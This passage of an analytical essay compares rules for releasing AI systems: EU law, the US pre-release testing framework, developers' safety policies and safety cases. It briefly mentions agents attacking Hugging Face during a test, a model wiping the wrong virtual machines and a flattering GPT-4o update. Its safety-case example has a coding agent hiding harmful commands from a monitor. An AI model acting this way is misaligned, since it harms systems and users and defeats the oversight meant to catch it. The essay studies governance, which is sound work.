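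The Commission doesn't approve models before release. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This leaves a gap if an agent causes damage during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

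Large recommenders fall under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which sets extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess risks such as harm to minors, public debate or users' wellbeing, and they must do so again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

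The Commission invoked the rule on new features in April 2024, after TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks, especially addiction, before launch, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

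The Commission could act without proof that the rewards had harmed anyone, because the missing assessment was itself a possible breach. This approach suits recommender systems, whose harms may be slow and hard to trace. However, a gradual change in ranking is less likely to attract attention than a new app, and the platform is the first to judge whether a change is critical.

### Washington's voluntary tests

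The United States has no general law requiring approval of AI models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

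Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which was already public. In practice, everyone lost access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare (2026) reports that the models returned on July 1.

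On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared a broad release in early July.

Critics on the left and right reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, which leans left, calls the system licensing in all but name, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government intervened arbitrarily and after release. It also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

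The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the test measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Publishing a cyberattack test could help attackers, but the government could disclose the procedure, the grounds for refusal and the number of models it has held back without revealing any test questions.

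Until it does, outsiders can't estimate how much a clearance should raise their confidence. Even a strict test of hacking ability would provide little evidence about other faults. The series the government cleared in July included GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cleaned up the wrong virtual machines.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give early access to allies or hold back a competitor's model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

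On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further voluntary agreement with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, largely welcomes that approach but thinks it leaves open other questions about governing these models.

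How useful these audits are will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while external auditors may lack access to critical data. They also distinguish an audit, which usually examines a finished system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. Their assurance method looked useful in trials on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool. They did not test whether a better process leads to better results, because doing so would take long studies across many organisations.

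### What AI companies require of themselves

Leading developers have their own release policies, which focus on catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though some governments have begun writing parts of them into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments.

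OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. If a model reaches a "High" level of ability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development too. The policy also applies to significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides.

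OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and judge that its own release would not meaningfully add to the danger. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, another model with that ability may do little extra harm. But its availability elsewhere isn't evidence that the second model is safe, and several companies could each cite the others' releases as a reason to lower their standards.

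Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe. It also does this before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A powerful agent can damage systems or steal data even if it is only used inside the company.

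Anthropic's written policy has become less strict. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports, arguing that pausing would achieve little if competitors continued.

That November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. He also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. He said no incident had prompted these steps.

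The pause shows that a developer can hold back a product without a regulator's order, even when it loses sales by doing so. It also makes Anthropic's decisions to release more informative. But Anthropic alone will decide when the filters are good enough, and nobody outside the company could have forced the pause or can prolong it.

Catastrophic-risk policies don't cover most ordinary failures. A model that can't help anyone make weapons may still flatter people in a crisis or misstate a refund rule, so compliance with these policies isn't evidence that it suits a business's customers. Companies have other checks for such faults, including the behavioural tests OpenAI promised after its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

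### Safety cases

Google DeepMind uses safety cases in its reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have used them for decades. Britain made them compulsory for offshore platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

A safety case has to explain why test results are enough, rather than just list them as a test report does. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each to evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make about an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches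 for it.

Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent is safe enough for a million internal tasks a month. The argument might run as follows:

1. Tests on realistic tasks suggest that the agent attempts a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a month.
2. A monitor stops 95% of these attempts, so about five a month succeed.
3. Backups and limited permissions keep the damage from each one below $10,000.
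4. The company can accept losses of up to $50,000 a month.

Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer challenge each part of it. If the agent writes its harmful commands in a form the monitor often misses, the monitor might stop only half the attempts, and 50 a month would succeed. If the agent has access to customers' data, a dollar limit may leave out the most important harm. The case also applies only to internal coding, so the company couldn't use it to justify selling the agent to a hospital.

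A long safety case can still be poorly argued. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws that had been present for decades. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer.

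Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork, so its record of use weakened the process meant to check its safety. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reassurance.

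### How the requirements compare

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for comparing these systems of rules. It argues that permission should attach to a specific use, not to a model in general, because the same model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. In an experiment it cites, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

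One proposal would require six things of any high-stakes deployment: a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, a named person or body responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise, and permission depends on the lowest score, not the average. A hospital system with five of the six would be refused permission even though its average would be 83%.

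The next table compares the rules by how independent the checks are, how well the evidence fits the use, and what power there is to stop a release.

| Rules | Who checks before release | What the evidence covers | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | The bank's validators or outsiders it hires | The bank's own use | The bank; supervisors can act against unsafe practices |
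| EU rules for credit scores, from December 2027 | The provider | The stated purpose | The provider before release; authorities afterwards |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The provider, often with outside evaluators | Serious risks across many uses | The provider before release; the Commission afterwards |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, with a yearly outside audit | Risks to users and society | The platform before launch; the Commission can order urgent measures afterwards |
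| US framework for frontier models | Government agencies | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Officially the developer; in practice also the government |
| AI companies' own policies | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Mainly catastrophic risks | The company's leaders |

The US frontier framework has the most independent testers and, in practice, the strongest power to stop a release, but its evidence has the narrowest scope. Bank guidance calls for evidence that closely fits the use, but the bank controls the checks. The EU's rules for credit scores have a clear purpose and real penalties, but they don't require an independent review before the first applicant receives a score.

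Konrad and colleagues' standard would expose these gaps, but it gives credit for documents, and an organisation can write a monitoring plan without acting on the results. The Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and named officials responsible for it.

### The costs of demanding evidence first

Tests delay useful products as well as harmful ones. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Compliance can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many customers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

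How much a delay costs depends on how quickly people would notice a fault without it. Suppose a hospital tool has a 70% chance of working. It would save ten lives a month if it works and cost 20 a month if it doesn't. A two-month study would show which is true, and hospitals would then use the tool only if it works. The average results over a year would be:

| Decision | Average lives saved in 12 months |
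|---|---|
| Release now, and nobody notices a fault | 12 |
| Release now, and hospitals notice a fault and stop after one month | 78 |
| Study first, then release only if it works | 70 |

Releasing the tool now saves one life a month on average until hospitals discover whether it works, and seven a month after that. Studying it first is better if hospitals would otherwise take more than about ten weeks to notice a fault. The same reasoning favours gathering evidence before release for credit scores and medical predictions, whose errors can stay hidden for years, and quicker release for a writing assistant whose mistakes are obvious to the user and easy to undo.

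The averages don't show who bears the risk. In the 30% of cases where the tool is harmful, early release kills about 20 patients in the first month, most of whom would never have agreed to the risk. Similarly, loan applicants usually can't choose which score a lender uses.

Supporters of quick release can answer that patients don't choose delay either. If the tool works, it would have prevented 20 deaths during the two-month study. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, but those 20 deaths still matter. Hospitals could reduce both harms by running the study as a limited release, with patients' consent and a rule for ending it early if the results are clear.

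Compliance paperwork is a separate problem because it causes delay without adding much evidence. One review that Konrad and colleagues cite found that only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included plans for a prospective study after release. A regulator could drop some of the paperwork and instead require one independent test on realistic cases, with the criteria for failure agreed in advance. For a low-risk product, the test might take a few days.
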